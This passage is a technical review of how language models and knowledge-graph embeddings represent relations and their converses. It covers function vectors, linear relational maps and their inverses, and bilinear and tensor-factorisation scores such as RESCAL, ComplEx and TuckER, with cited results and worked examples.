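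With the country-to-capital vector added at layer 9 of 28, GPT-J named the right capital 83.2 per cent of the time on prompts that gave only the name of a country. This figure counts only countries that GPT-J got right when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary text. After "When you think of" and the name of a country, it raised the share of continuations that named the capital from 7.4 to 72.4 per cent.

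Todd and colleagues give three reasons why function vectors are not offsets between words. First, a function vector for antonyms works, with an accuracy of 48.2 per cent. "Big" and "small" are antonyms of each other, so a fixed offset that worked in both directions would have to be zero, just as it would for spouses. Second, function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, where a simple offset should still work, as the vectors of Merullo and colleagues do. Third, they built vectors that directly decode to the same output words as each function vector, and these worked less well. For capitals, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 29.0 per cent even when the new vector matched the function vector's decoded output across the whole vocabulary.

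A function vector seems to act more like a switch than an offset. Suppose a later layer looks up the capital of whatever country is in the residual stream, but only when the activation's inner product with v exceeds some threshold. Adding v turns the lookup on. The lookup can be any function, including one that swaps "big" and "small". Subtracting v only keeps the lookup off. Finding the country for a given capital takes another lookup, which −v need not turn on.

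### Does subtracting the vector produce the converse?

There seems to be no published test of whether subtracting the offset gives the converse of a relation between two entities, such as country and capital, though one could exist in the large literature on steering. The closest result is from Merullo and colleagues, who report that subtracting the capitalising vector turns the first letter of a word into lower case, much as adding the vector capitalises it.

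The evidence for this claim is less clear. It comes from questions about the colours of objects, asked after removing feed-forward networks from the top third of GPT-2 Medium. When the right answer began with a capital letter, adding the vector raised accuracy from 4.5 to 29.5 per cent, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to zero. Subtraction could have had this effect either by producing lower-case words or by breaking the model. When the right answer was in lower case, subtracting the vector also lowered accuracy, though less than adding it did. Letter case is an attribute of one word, like the male⇒female concept of Park and colleagues, so a sign change is a more plausible way to represent the converse here than for parenthood.

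Todd and colleagues had the material for a better test. They extracted one function vector for "next item" and another for "previous item" from the same pairs in opposite orders. Both worked in GPT-J. Given "Sunday", the model produced "Monday" with the first vector and "Saturday" with the second. They did not report the cosine between the two vectors or try subtracting either one. They did find that adding and subtracting function vectors sometimes works for other tasks. They took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted directly from that task. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, however, the composed vector did worse than the direct one, at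 37 against 73 per cent.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested both directions of several tasks in Llama-7B. A task vector is like a function vector, except that it is the whole activation at the last token of the example prompt. They also mixed the two directions in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b", and extracted a single vector for both.

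| Task | Vector, first to second | Vector, second to first | One vector for both | Examples of both in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

A separate vector for each direction of a relation worked, but a single vector for both directions mostly failed. Letter case is the clearest example. The model made no mistakes when given the examples themselves, but with the single vector it produced the right letter in an almost random case. For tense and translation, the model also did poorly with the examples, so the single vector doesn't explain all the errors. We can't tell from these results whether the two separate vectors are opposites.

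Dong and colleagues also analyse a simplified transformer, and their equations suggest that changing a task vector's sign may be the wrong way to get the converse relation. In that model, a task vector works like a single example with an input part x and an output part y, and the next layer applies the matrix yxᵀ to the new input. Changing the sign of the whole vector has no effect, because (−y)(−x)ᵀ = yxᵀ. To get the converse, x and y must be exchanged, which gives the transpose, xyᵀ. The simplified model can't fully explain real models, though, because yxᵀ turns every input into a multiple of y and so could not give a different capital for each country.

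A direct test would extract function vectors for country-to-capital and capital-to-country from separate prompts and check whether subtracting one works as well as adding the other. The cosine similarity between them would be harder to interpret. The vectors probably share a component for answering in the format of the examples, which could make the cosine positive even if the parts specific to each relation were opposite. Subtracting the average function vector of many unrelated tasks would remove some of this component.

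## A relation as a linear map from one entity to the other

A fixed offset moves every subject by the same amount, so siblings must have the same vector if they share a mother. A matrix can ignore some of the differences between subjects, which allows it to send two different children to the same mother. The model of the relation is then

o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every pair. In the relation "has mother", for example, the subject s is the child and the object o is the mother. The map gives one output for each input, so it suits "has mother" (if each child has one mother) better than "has parent".

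Paccanaro and Hinton proposed linear relational embedding (LRE) in 2001. According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025), the original version represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, with no bias term b. Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices to fit together. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Evan Hernandez and colleagues looked for similar maps in language models that were not trained to have them.

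### Estimating the map from derivatives

GPT-J continues the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the activation in a middle layer at the last token of the name, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model decodes the next word. The layers in between compute o = F(s), where F is nonlinear and depends on the rest of the prompt.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of F's derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the output changes as coordinate j of the input changes. Near a particular subject s₀,

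F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which has the form Ws + b. Hernandez and colleagues calculated J and the bias for eight subjects of each relation and averaged them. They also multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, because the averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another.

Derivatives describe small changes, so the map works for subjects that are far apart only if F is close to linear over the whole range of subjects. W comes from the model's own computation and, unlike a probe, is not trained on the right answers, although the researchers did search for the best layer for each relation.

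Each map received two scores. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's output decodes to the same first token as the model's own output. Causality is the success rate of edits based on the map. For example, one edit shifted the model's activation for Miles Davis by the amount the map predicted would change his instrument to Cat Stevens's. The edit counted as a success if "guitar" became the model's top prediction.

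Almost half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 0.6 in GPT-J. The average was 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.81 for causality. For a country's capital, faithfulness was between 0.84 and 0.87, depending on the wording of the prompt, and causality was at least 0.92. For a person's occupation, faithfulness was about 0.4 and causality about 0.6. Faithfulness was lowest for a company's chief executive, where no linear method scored above 0.06, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The relations that failed most clearly had people or companies as objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

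These maps can recover facts the model learned in training, even when the prompt contradicts them. In one experiment, the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the sentence again, which led GPT-J to complete it with "Oslo". Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was right 2 per cent of the time, while the map applied to the subject's activation ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent of cases. The model may therefore need a different mechanism for a family that exists only in the prompt.

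### Inverting the map

If o = Ws + b and W has an inverse, then

s = W⁻¹(o − b)

This gives the converse with no further fitting, so the encoding passes the read-out test with matrix inversion as the fixed operation. But W has an inverse only if it never sends two different vectors to the same place. Beth and Ben have the same mother, so W·Beth + b = W·Ben + b, and therefore

W(Beth − Ben) = 0

No matrix that sends a nonzero vector to zero has an inverse. Whatever distinguishes Beth from Ben, the map has discarded it.

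For example, leave out b and give three children and two mothers these vectors:

- Beth (1, 0, 1), Ben (1, 0, 2) and Dan (0, 1, 3)
- Alice (2, 0, 0), the mother of Beth and Ben, and Carol (0, 2, 0), the mother of Dan

The matrix that sends each child to the right mother is W(x, y, z) = (2x, 2y, 0). No other matrix does this, because the three children's vectors are linearly independent. Beth and Ben are both Alice's children and their vectors differ only in the third coordinate, so W's output can't depend on that coordinate. Because W is linear, this holds for every input, including Dan's vector.

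The pseudo-inverse W† returns the smallest vector that W sends to a given output, or as close to it as possible. Here it is W†(x, y, z) = (x/2, y/2, 0), which gives

- W†Alice = (1, 0, 0)
- W†Carol = (0, 1, 0)

The first result contains only what W uses to identify a child of Alice. It is not Beth, Ben or their average, which is (1, 0, 1.5). The child closest to the second result is Beth, at a distance of about 1.7, while Dan, Carol's only child, is 3 away.

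The results are more useful as directions. The vector (1, 0, 0) has an inner product of 1 with Beth and Ben and 0 with Dan, while (0, 1, 0) has an inner product of 0 with Beth and Ben and 1 with Dan. So the pseudo-inverse turns Alice's vector into a linear feature for "has mother Alice", and the same matrix produces such a feature for every mother. But as with atomic features, finding Alice's children still requires their activations, which a question about Alice alone does not provide.

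The same example shows how the edits work. To give Ben a different mother, add

W†(Carol − Alice) = (−1, 1, 0)

to his vector. The result is (0, 1, 2), which W sends to Carol. Ben keeps his third coordinate, so he is still distinct from Dan. However, this edit changes Ben's activation during one run of the model, and a question about Carol's children, asked in another run, does not use that activation. A high causality score is therefore good evidence that the model uses the map in one direction, but it does not meet the edit test.

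In a real model, W rarely maps any direction exactly to zero. It stretches or shrinks the input by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. In the example, they are 2, 2 and 0. If one of them were 0.01 instead of 0, an exact inverse would multiply any noise in that direction by 100. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the largest singular values when they inverted W. Causality improved as they kept more, up to 256, and then declined. Faithfulness, which tests W in the forward direction, did not decline, so the small singular values harm only the inverse.

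### The two ends of the map lie in different layers

Even for a one-to-one relation, the map for the converse need not be W⁻¹. The LRE for "has mother" maps the child's middle-layer vector to the mother's final-layer vector, so its inverse maps the mother's final-layer vector to the child's middle-layer vector. But the LRE for "has child" would map the mother's middle-layer vector to the child's final-layer vector.

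Suppose that a matrix T carries each person's middle-layer vector to the final-layer vector for the same person. If we again leave out the biases, the map for the converse is

TW⁻¹T

The T on the right converts the mother's vector to its final-layer form, W⁻¹ gives the child's middle-layer vector, and the T on the left converts that vector to its final-layer form. This product generally differs from W⁻¹, even if the model answers both questions perfectly. A researcher who compared W⁻¹ with a separately estimated map for the converse could therefore wrongly conclude that the two maps are unrelated. One could try to estimate T from prompts that make the model repeat a name, but a single linear T might not exist.

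The final-layer vector may also fail to identify the mother, because it is used to predict the next token, which is often just a first name or part of one. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that 61 per cent of the distinct mothers in the data set of Hernandez and colleagues share a first token with another mother. If the vector encodes only "Mary", no function of it can recover the child of one particular Mary.

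### Directions such as "located in France"

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the pseudo-inverse W† to find concept directions. They first estimated W and b for a relation such as "is located in the country of". To get a direction for "located in France" in the space of city activations, they computed W†(o − b) for each activation o of "France" in prompts about French cities, averaged the results, and scaled the average to length one. They classified a city by choosing the country whose direction had the largest inner product with the city's activation.

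They reduced the problems with the final layer by averaging the activations over all tokens of the object's name and taking them from an earlier layer, such as layer 21 of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared the resulting directions with those from a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, and with the average of the activations for each object.

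| Method | Llama 2: accuracy | Llama 2: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average activation | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

To measure causality, they subtracted the direction for the true object and added the one for a new object at every layer. They counted the edit as a success if the new object became more probable than the true one. Hernandez and colleagues required the new object to become the top prediction, which is harder, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

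The inverted map probably beats the average because the average includes everything the French cities in the sample have in common, such as a French-looking name. The inverted map mainly keeps what affects the model's answer about the country.

These results show that the pseudo-inverse produces useful directions, but they do not test the converse. The classifier chooses among countries for a given city, while a test of the converse would choose among cities for a given country. Chanin and colleagues also excluded one-to-one relations such as country and capital, because a direction for "capital of France" has only one subject, which leaves none for testing. An inverse has the best chance of identifying a single entity in these one-to-one relations.

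### Hierarchies of concepts

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They estimated a separate map from the narrower concept to the broader one at each step, in five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. The pseudo-inverse then gave directions such as "part of Japan".

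The test concepts came from branches not used to estimate the maps. For locations, the maps were estimated on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The direction for "part of Japan" came from a map estimated without any Asian places, so the map must capture something general about how places relate to the regions that contain them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations, and causality from 0.35 for research topics to 0.67 for locations. The support vector machine did worse in every domain on both measures, even though it had seen some of the test data. One edit made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but another failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

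Accuracy and causality peaked when the pseudo-inverse kept about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions in the activations. These correspond to the two dimensions out of three in the example with the mothers. The direction for "part of Japan" lies in this smaller subspace, so it leaves out most of what distinguishes one Japanese city from another. A single vector also could not identify all of those cities. At the lowest level of the location hierarchy, each region contains about 106 places on average (27,971 places in 263 regions).

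The subspaces differ between domains. When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, also had accuracies of 0.58 to 0.90 but causality scores of only 0.12 to 0.55. So a direction from an inverted map can classify concepts well but have little influence on the model's answers.

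### Why some relations fit

Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness for 28 of the 47 relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. These are some of their results:

| Relation | Average number of subjects per object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Person to native language | 30.6 | 0.92 |
| City to country | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Company to headquarters | 4.1 | 0.54 |
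| Country to currency | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Person to mother | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A one-to-one relation is easier to invert but not necessarily more linear. Capitals and fathers both have about one subject per object in these data, yet the map scores 0.88 on capitals and 0.07 on fathers. It does badly on parenthood in particular, perhaps partly because the model doesn't know the answers. The researchers scored every person in the data set, not just the facts that the model gets right. They also chose the layer and the scaling constant using the same subjects that they scored, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

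They suggest that a map is faithful when the subject's activation makes the answer prominent before the prompt asks for it. To test this, they averaged Jacobians over entities of the same type in the prompt "[name] is known for". They applied the averaged Jacobian to each subject and recorded how highly the output ranked the model's answer to the question about the relation. The procedure uses no information about the relation, but its ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

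If this is right, a relation could be linear in one direction only. A product's activation may make its manufacturer prominent, while the manufacturer's activation makes that product no more prominent than hundreds of others. Counts from OLMo's training data also suggest this. The linear map was more faithful for relations where documents that mention the subject often mention the object too (a correlation of 0.45), and less faithful where documents that mention the object often mention the subject (−0.41). Taking the converse swaps these two quantities, so the map might be more faithful when it runs from the less frequently mentioned entity to the more frequently mentioned one. Rohweder and colleagues call these correlations exploratory and did not test converses.

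They also found that the bias can contain much of the information that identifies the relation. They compared the maps for capital and largest city on 22 countries. The capital map produced the correct capital for 12 of them. It still produced 12 correct capitals when its W was replaced with the W from the largest-city map, but none with b alone. When the largest-city map was given the capital map's W, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. W seems to bring out facts about the country in general, while b selects the kind of answer. If so, inverting W alone produces little that is specific to "capital of".

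Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties rather than distinct relations. For example, the map from capital cities to their countries and the map from foods to their countries both extract a general "country of" property. This is why they could compress a collection of maps into a small tensor with little loss.

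Grammatical relations depend less on the bias than other relations do. Xia and Kalita compared Ws alone with the full map, which includes the bias, in GPT-J. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, Ws alone was 90 per cent faithful and the full map 95 per cent. For other relations, the figures were 40 and 61 per cent. The relations between word forms are also mostly close to one-to-one, which makes them the best candidates for a converse given by an inverse matrix, but Xia and Kalita did not test the inverse.

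Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of why such maps exist. They prove that a small transformer can store facts compactly if each subject's embedding is a sum of codes for its attributes, one for each relation, and later layers only select the code for the relation being queried. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 16 relations among 4,096 entities, each relation a random one-to-one pairing. With enough dimensions, a separate linear map for each relation recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly. When they made the smallest change to a subject's vector that would swap one attribute, the model's answer for that relation usually changed to match, while its answers for the other relations stayed the same.

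In this toy model, the converse of every relation has exactly one answer, but inverting one relation's map gives only part of the subject's embedding. To construct whole embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues stacked the maps for all the relations and applied the pseudo-inverse of the stack to a complete set of new attributes. The network answered many questions about these new facts without retraining. So all of a person's attributes together can determine that person's vector, but one attribute, such as the mother, usually can't.

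### Linear error by type of relation

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, used a more general definition of a linear relation. They look for two matrices, L and R, such that

Ls + Ro = 0

if s and o are related, and not otherwise. The map o = Ws is the special case in which L is W and R is minus the identity. Their error is the average squared length of Ls + Ro over related pairs, under the condition that it is at least 1 for every unrelated pair in the sample. They applied it to 40 relations between words in GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and in two transformers.

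| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and derivation (word forms) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic (such as country and language) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexical (such as part and whole) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

This definition treats the two entities alike, so swapping L and R gives the condition for the converse, with the same error. The definition therefore passes the read-out test by construction, but comparing the errors cannot show whether a model encodes a relation better in one direction than in the other.

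Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that one-to-one relations are more likely to be linear than many-to-many ones. Part of this follows from the definition, whatever the embeddings are like. Suppose that the data pair India with Hindi and English, and Britain with English only. The condition is then zero for (India, Hindi), (India, English) and (Britain, English). Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives

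L·Britain + R·Hindi = 0

which wrongly makes Hindi a language of Britain. This is the problem that half-siblings caused for fixed offsets, and no choice of vectors for the four words avoids it.

The zeros for word forms are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers measured the error on the same pairs they used for the fit. Each derivational relation had at most 202 related pairs, but two GloVe vectors side by side have 600 coordinates, so a one-to-one relation usually has a solution with zero error even if the vectors are random. Xia and Kalita's results for word forms are more convincing because they tested their maps on new words.

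### Both directions of one relation

None of these studies appears to compare a map estimated for a relation with one estimated for its converse from the same pairs. Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations, which Chanin and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues also used, but no two of these relations are converses. The closest are "country to capital" and "city to country", but the second covers cities that are not capitals. In their main experiments, Sakata and colleagues estimate maps only from narrower concepts to broader ones.

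*All or None* (2024) formally defines relational linearity. According to Rohweder and colleagues, its main result is that, under suitable conditions, either all models that give the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do. Linearity would then depend on what a model predicts, not on how its weights encode the predictions. But the questions "Who is Beth's mother?" and "Who is Alice's child?" lead to separate predictions, so linearity for one does not imply linearity for the other.

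The closest experiment is in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), which compares several kinds of probe on eight family relations. It tests whether the parameters fitted to one relation, such as "husband", can be converted into a probe for its converse, "wife". Even in models that had overcome the reversal curse, linear maps scored near or below the baseline on these tests, while bilinear probes did far better.

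## Scoring pairs of entities: bilinear forms and tensor factorisations

A linear map has to reproduce the object's vector, and it discards whatever distinguishes two subjects that share an object. A score only has to be high for related pairs and low for the rest. The bilinear score takes the vectors of two entities and a matrix M for the relation, and returns a single number:

f(s, o) = sᵀMo

This score is the sum of Mᵢⱼsᵢoⱼ over all i and j. Each term multiplies a coordinate of the subject by a coordinate of the object so, unlike a separable score, it depends on both entities together. The relation holds if the score exceeds a threshold, which is zero in the examples below.

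### The transpose scores the converse

A single number equals its own transpose, so

sᵀMo = (sᵀMo)ᵀ = oᵀMᵀs

The right-hand side is a bilinear score with matrix Mᵀ and the object in first place. If M scores "is the parent of", then Mᵀ scores "is the child of" and gives the same fact the same score. The encoding therefore passes the read-out test, with the transpose as the fixed operation.

For example, let M have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so that the score is s₁o₂, and give the two families these vectors:

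- Alice (1, 0) and Beth (0, 1)
- Carol (−1, 0) and Dan (0, −1)

The pair (Alice, Beth) scores 1 × 1 = 1, and (Carol, Dan) scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. The pairs (Alice, Dan) and (Carol, Beth) score −1, and the other twelve ordered pairs score 0. So M accepts the two true pairs and rejects the other fourteen. No score that treats each person separately can do this. The transpose of M has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it gives the score s₂o₁ and accepts only (Beth, Alice) and (Dan, Carol).

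Siblings can have different vectors. If Ben is at (0, 2), his score as Alice's child is 2, so he also counts as her child. Half-siblings cause no contradiction either. If the vectors of all the entities are linearly independent, then for any choice of scores for the pairs, some M produces those scores, so any relation between the entities can be represented.

The transpose can also be useful even when the inverse does not exist. The earlier map W(x, y, z) = (2x, 2y, 0), which sends Beth and Ben to their mother Alice and Dan to Carol, has no inverse. Its transpose sends Alice to (4, 0, 0), which has an inner product of 4 with Beth and with Ben and 0 with Dan. These scores identify all of Alice's children without reconstructing their vectors.

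The encoding can pass the edit test too. Moving Beth to (0, −1) raises her score with Carol to 1 and lowers her score with Alice to −1, and the scores for the converse change by the same amounts. Changing an entry of M also changes the matching entry of Mᵀ. Both kinds of edit carry over to the converse only if the model computes both answers from the same matrix and vectors.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

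Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A, which equals minus its transpose:

M = S + A, where S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and A = (M − Mᵀ)/2

Transposing the sum gives Mᵀ = S − A. Passing to the converse therefore leaves the symmetric part alone and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part. In the example, the parts contribute these amounts:

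| Pair | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part | "Parent of" (sum) | "Child of" (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Beth | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Beth, Alice | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| Alice, Dan | −½ | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| Dan, Alice | −½ | ½ | 0 | −1 |

Here the symmetric part measures whether two people belong to the same family, and the antisymmetric part helps to determine which of them is the parent. Neither part is enough alone, because the symmetric part gives Alice and Beth the same score in both orders, and the antisymmetric part wrongly gives a positive score to Dan as Alice's parent.

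The split also distinguishes the converse from the negation. Taking the converse changes the sign of only the antisymmetric part of M. Changing the sign of all of M gives (Alice, Dan) a score of 1, which is right for "is not the parent of" but wrong for "is the child of".

A symmetric matrix is enough to score a symmetric relation, such as marriage, and an antisymmetric matrix is enough for an ordering. Suppose that each person's vector is (age, 1) and that M has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The score is then the subject's age minus the object's age, which is the single-axis encoding of "is older than". Transposing this matrix, or any other antisymmetric matrix, is the same as changing its sign.

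### One direction in the space of pairs

The outer product soᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is sᵢoⱼ. The bilinear score multiplies each of these entries by the matching entry of M and adds up the results, so it is the inner product of the two matrices written out as vectors. *SimplE Embedding for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Kazemi and Poole, 2018) describes one of the earliest models of this kind in this way.

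So a relation is a single direction again, but in a space of entity pairs instead of entities. If an entity's vector has 4,096 coordinates, the space of pairs has about 16.8 million. Swapping the two entities transposes their outer product, so the direction for the converse has the same numbers as the original in transposed positions.

The score is linear in the outer product but quadratic in the activations, so it is not a linear feature in the usual sense, and a linear probe on the two activations side by side cannot compute it. A researcher also cannot steer a model by adding M to the residual stream, because M is a matrix and the residual stream is a vector. Fixing one of the two entities gives an ordinary direction. In the example, M times Beth is (1, 0), which picks out Beth's parent, and Mᵀ times Alice is (0, 1), which picks out Alice's child. One matrix thus generates a "parent of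 X" direction and a "child of X" direction for every person, in place of thousands of unrelated atomic features.

Transformers compute bilinear scores in their attention heads. How much one position reads from another depends on the dot product of a query from the first and a key from the second, both of which are linear functions of the activations. This score controls where information goes, so it would take further evidence to show that some head's matrix represents parenthood. In models that read from left to right, the later position always supplies the query.

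### Factorising a knowledge graph

Researchers developed most bilinear models to fill gaps in knowledge graphs. They arrange the facts in a three-way table, or tensor, with one axis for subjects, one for relations and one for objects. An entry is 1 if the graph contains the fact and 0 otherwise. Each relation is a slice of this tensor, and transposing the slice gives the converse. A factorisation approximates the whole tensor with short vectors for the entities and a few parameters for each relation. It has too few parameters to store every entry separately, so it must capture regularities across the facts, and these can lead it to give high scores to true facts that the graph lacks.

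Researchers usually test these models on facts held out from training. For each fact, they remove the subject or object and rank all the entities by the score the model gives them in its place. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

RESCAL, which Nickel and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the bilinear score with a full matrix for each relation. *Inter-domain Multi-relational Link Prediction* (2021) writes it for a whole slice X as

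X ≈ ARAᵀ

where the rows of A are the entity vectors and R is the relation's matrix. Each entity has one vector whether it is the subject or the object, as *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) points out. The transpose of R therefore scores the converse exactly. The drawback is size. With vectors of length 200, each relation needs 40,000 parameters, and RESCAL tends to overfit relations with few examples.

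DistMult keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which leaves one number wᵢ per coordinate:

f(s, o) = Σ wᵢsᵢoᵢ

DistMult can represent only the symmetric part of a relation. Its relation matrix is diagonal and therefore equals its transpose, so swapping s and o doesn't change the score. For example, "Alice is Beth's parent" and "Beth is Alice's parent" get the same score.

Even so, DistMult can do well on directed relations. *RotatE* collects results from different papers, which may have tuned the models differently. On FB15k, a set of general facts, DistMult reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.80, above the 0.69 of ComplEx, a model that does represent direction. DistMult does well there because most relations in FB15k join different kinds of thing. It gives "Obama has the nationality USA" the same score as "the USA has the nationality Obama", but the benchmark hardly ever tests the difference.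 On WN18, where nearly all the entities are words, DistMult again scored 0.80 but ComplEx scored 0.94. *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski, 2018) estimates that symmetry is a problem for 4 per cent of the test queries in FB15k and 60 per cent in WN18.

The same problem can arise when probing a language model. A symmetric score could pass a test on countries and capitals, since only a country can have a capital. Parenthood is a better test of direction, because both members of each pair are people and many people are both parents and children.

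### Two vectors for each entity

Canonical polyadic decomposition, or CP, dates from 1927. It gives every entity two vectors, h for when it is the subject and t for when it is the object, and every relation one vector v:

f(s, o) = Σ vᵢ h(s)ᵢ t(o)ᵢ

This model can represent an asymmetric relation because h(Alice) and t(Alice) differ, but no operation on v alone gives the converse. To score "Beth is the child of Alice", the model uses h(Beth) and t(Alice), whereas training on "Alice is the parent of Beth" adjusts h(Alice) and t(Beth). In an example from Kazemi and Poole, one relation records which people like which films, and another records which actors a film features. The first relation trains only the films' t vectors and the second trains only their h vectors, so nothing the model learns about a film's cast can help it predict who likes the film.

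Kazemi and Poole's own model, SimplE, ties the two vectors together through the converse. Each relation has a forward vector v and a backward vector v′, and the score is the average of two CP scores:

f(s, o) = ½ (Σ vᵢ h(s)ᵢ t(o)ᵢ + Σ v′ᵢ h(o)ᵢ t(s)ᵢ)

Training on any fact now updates all four entity vectors. Exchanging v and v′ gives the converse, and a relation with v = v′ is symmetric. Concatenating each entity's h and t turns SimplE into a bilinear score whose matrix has v in one off-diagonal block and v′ in the other. Transposing that matrix exchanges the blocks and so gives the converse.

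SimplE handles converses well, but *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (2018) proves that, except in trivial cases, SimplE cannot enforce a rule that one relation implies another, such as that every mother of a person is also a parent of that person.

### Complex numbers and rotations

ComplEx gives each entity one vector of complex numbers. A complex number a + bi is a pair of ordinary numbers, and its conjugate is a − bi. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, define the score as the real part of

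Σ wᵢ sᵢ ōᵢ

where ōᵢ is the conjugate of oᵢ. The conjugate makes the order matter. Each entity has slightly different vectors as subject and object, but one determines the other, so CP's problem does not arise.

For a single coordinate with weight w = u + vi, the score is a bilinear form in the real and imaginary parts of the entities' coordinates, with a matrix whose rows are (u, v) and (−v, u). The real part u gives the symmetric part of this matrix, and the imaginary part v gives the antisymmetric part. A relation with real weights is therefore symmetric, while the score of a relation with purely imaginary weights changes sign when its entities are swapped. Replacing w with its conjugate flips the sign of v, which transposes the matrix and gives the converse relation.

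Trouillon and colleagues tested several models on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. DistMult learned only the symmetric relation, CP failed on both, and RESCAL overfitted as its vectors gained dimensions. TransE, which represents relations as offsets, also did poorly, particularly on the antisymmetric relation.

They also explain why short vectors may be enough. Suppose a relation pairs each of n people with exactly one other, as marriage does. Its table of zeros and ones has rank n, so reproducing the table exactly takes vectors of length n. But a score only needs the right sign for each pair, and a matrix of rank 3 can achieve that for any n. ComplEx can do it with rank 6. In practice, separating the true pairs from the false ones in a space of fixed size takes more precision as people are added.

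*RotatE* also uses complex vectors. It measures the distance between s∘r and o, where ∘ multiplies matching coordinates. Every rᵢ has length one, so multiplying sᵢ by rᵢ only rotates it. The converse relation is the opposite rotation, given by the conjugate of r. A relation is symmetric if every rᵢ is 1 (no turn) or −1 (a half turn).

Rotation is closer to the bilinear score than it looks. The squared distance is

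‖s∘r − o‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖o‖² − 2 Re(Σ rᵢ sᵢ ōᵢ)

and the last term contains the ComplEx score with r as the weights. The first two terms concern each entity separately. They are what prevents a rotation from accepting several distinct objects exactly, whereas ComplEx can give any number of them a high score.

### A shared core

Balažević, Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *TuckER*, combine full matrices with short relation vectors. Their model has a core tensor W that all relations share, and its score is

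f(s, o) = Σ Wᵢⱼₖ sᵢ rⱼ oₖ

One can think of the core as a stack of prototype matrices Wⱼ. The relation vector r mixes them into a single matrix M = Σ rⱼWⱼ, which scores pairs of entities as in RESCAL. RESCAL, DistMult, ComplEx and SimplE are all special cases in which the core has a fixed pattern of zeros or each relation has its own prototype.

The transpose of M still scores the converse, but the model may have no relation vector that produces that transpose. If the core contained only the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), no mixture would give its transpose. A researcher could still transpose M by hand, so TuckER passes the read-out test, though it might have no vector for "is the child of".

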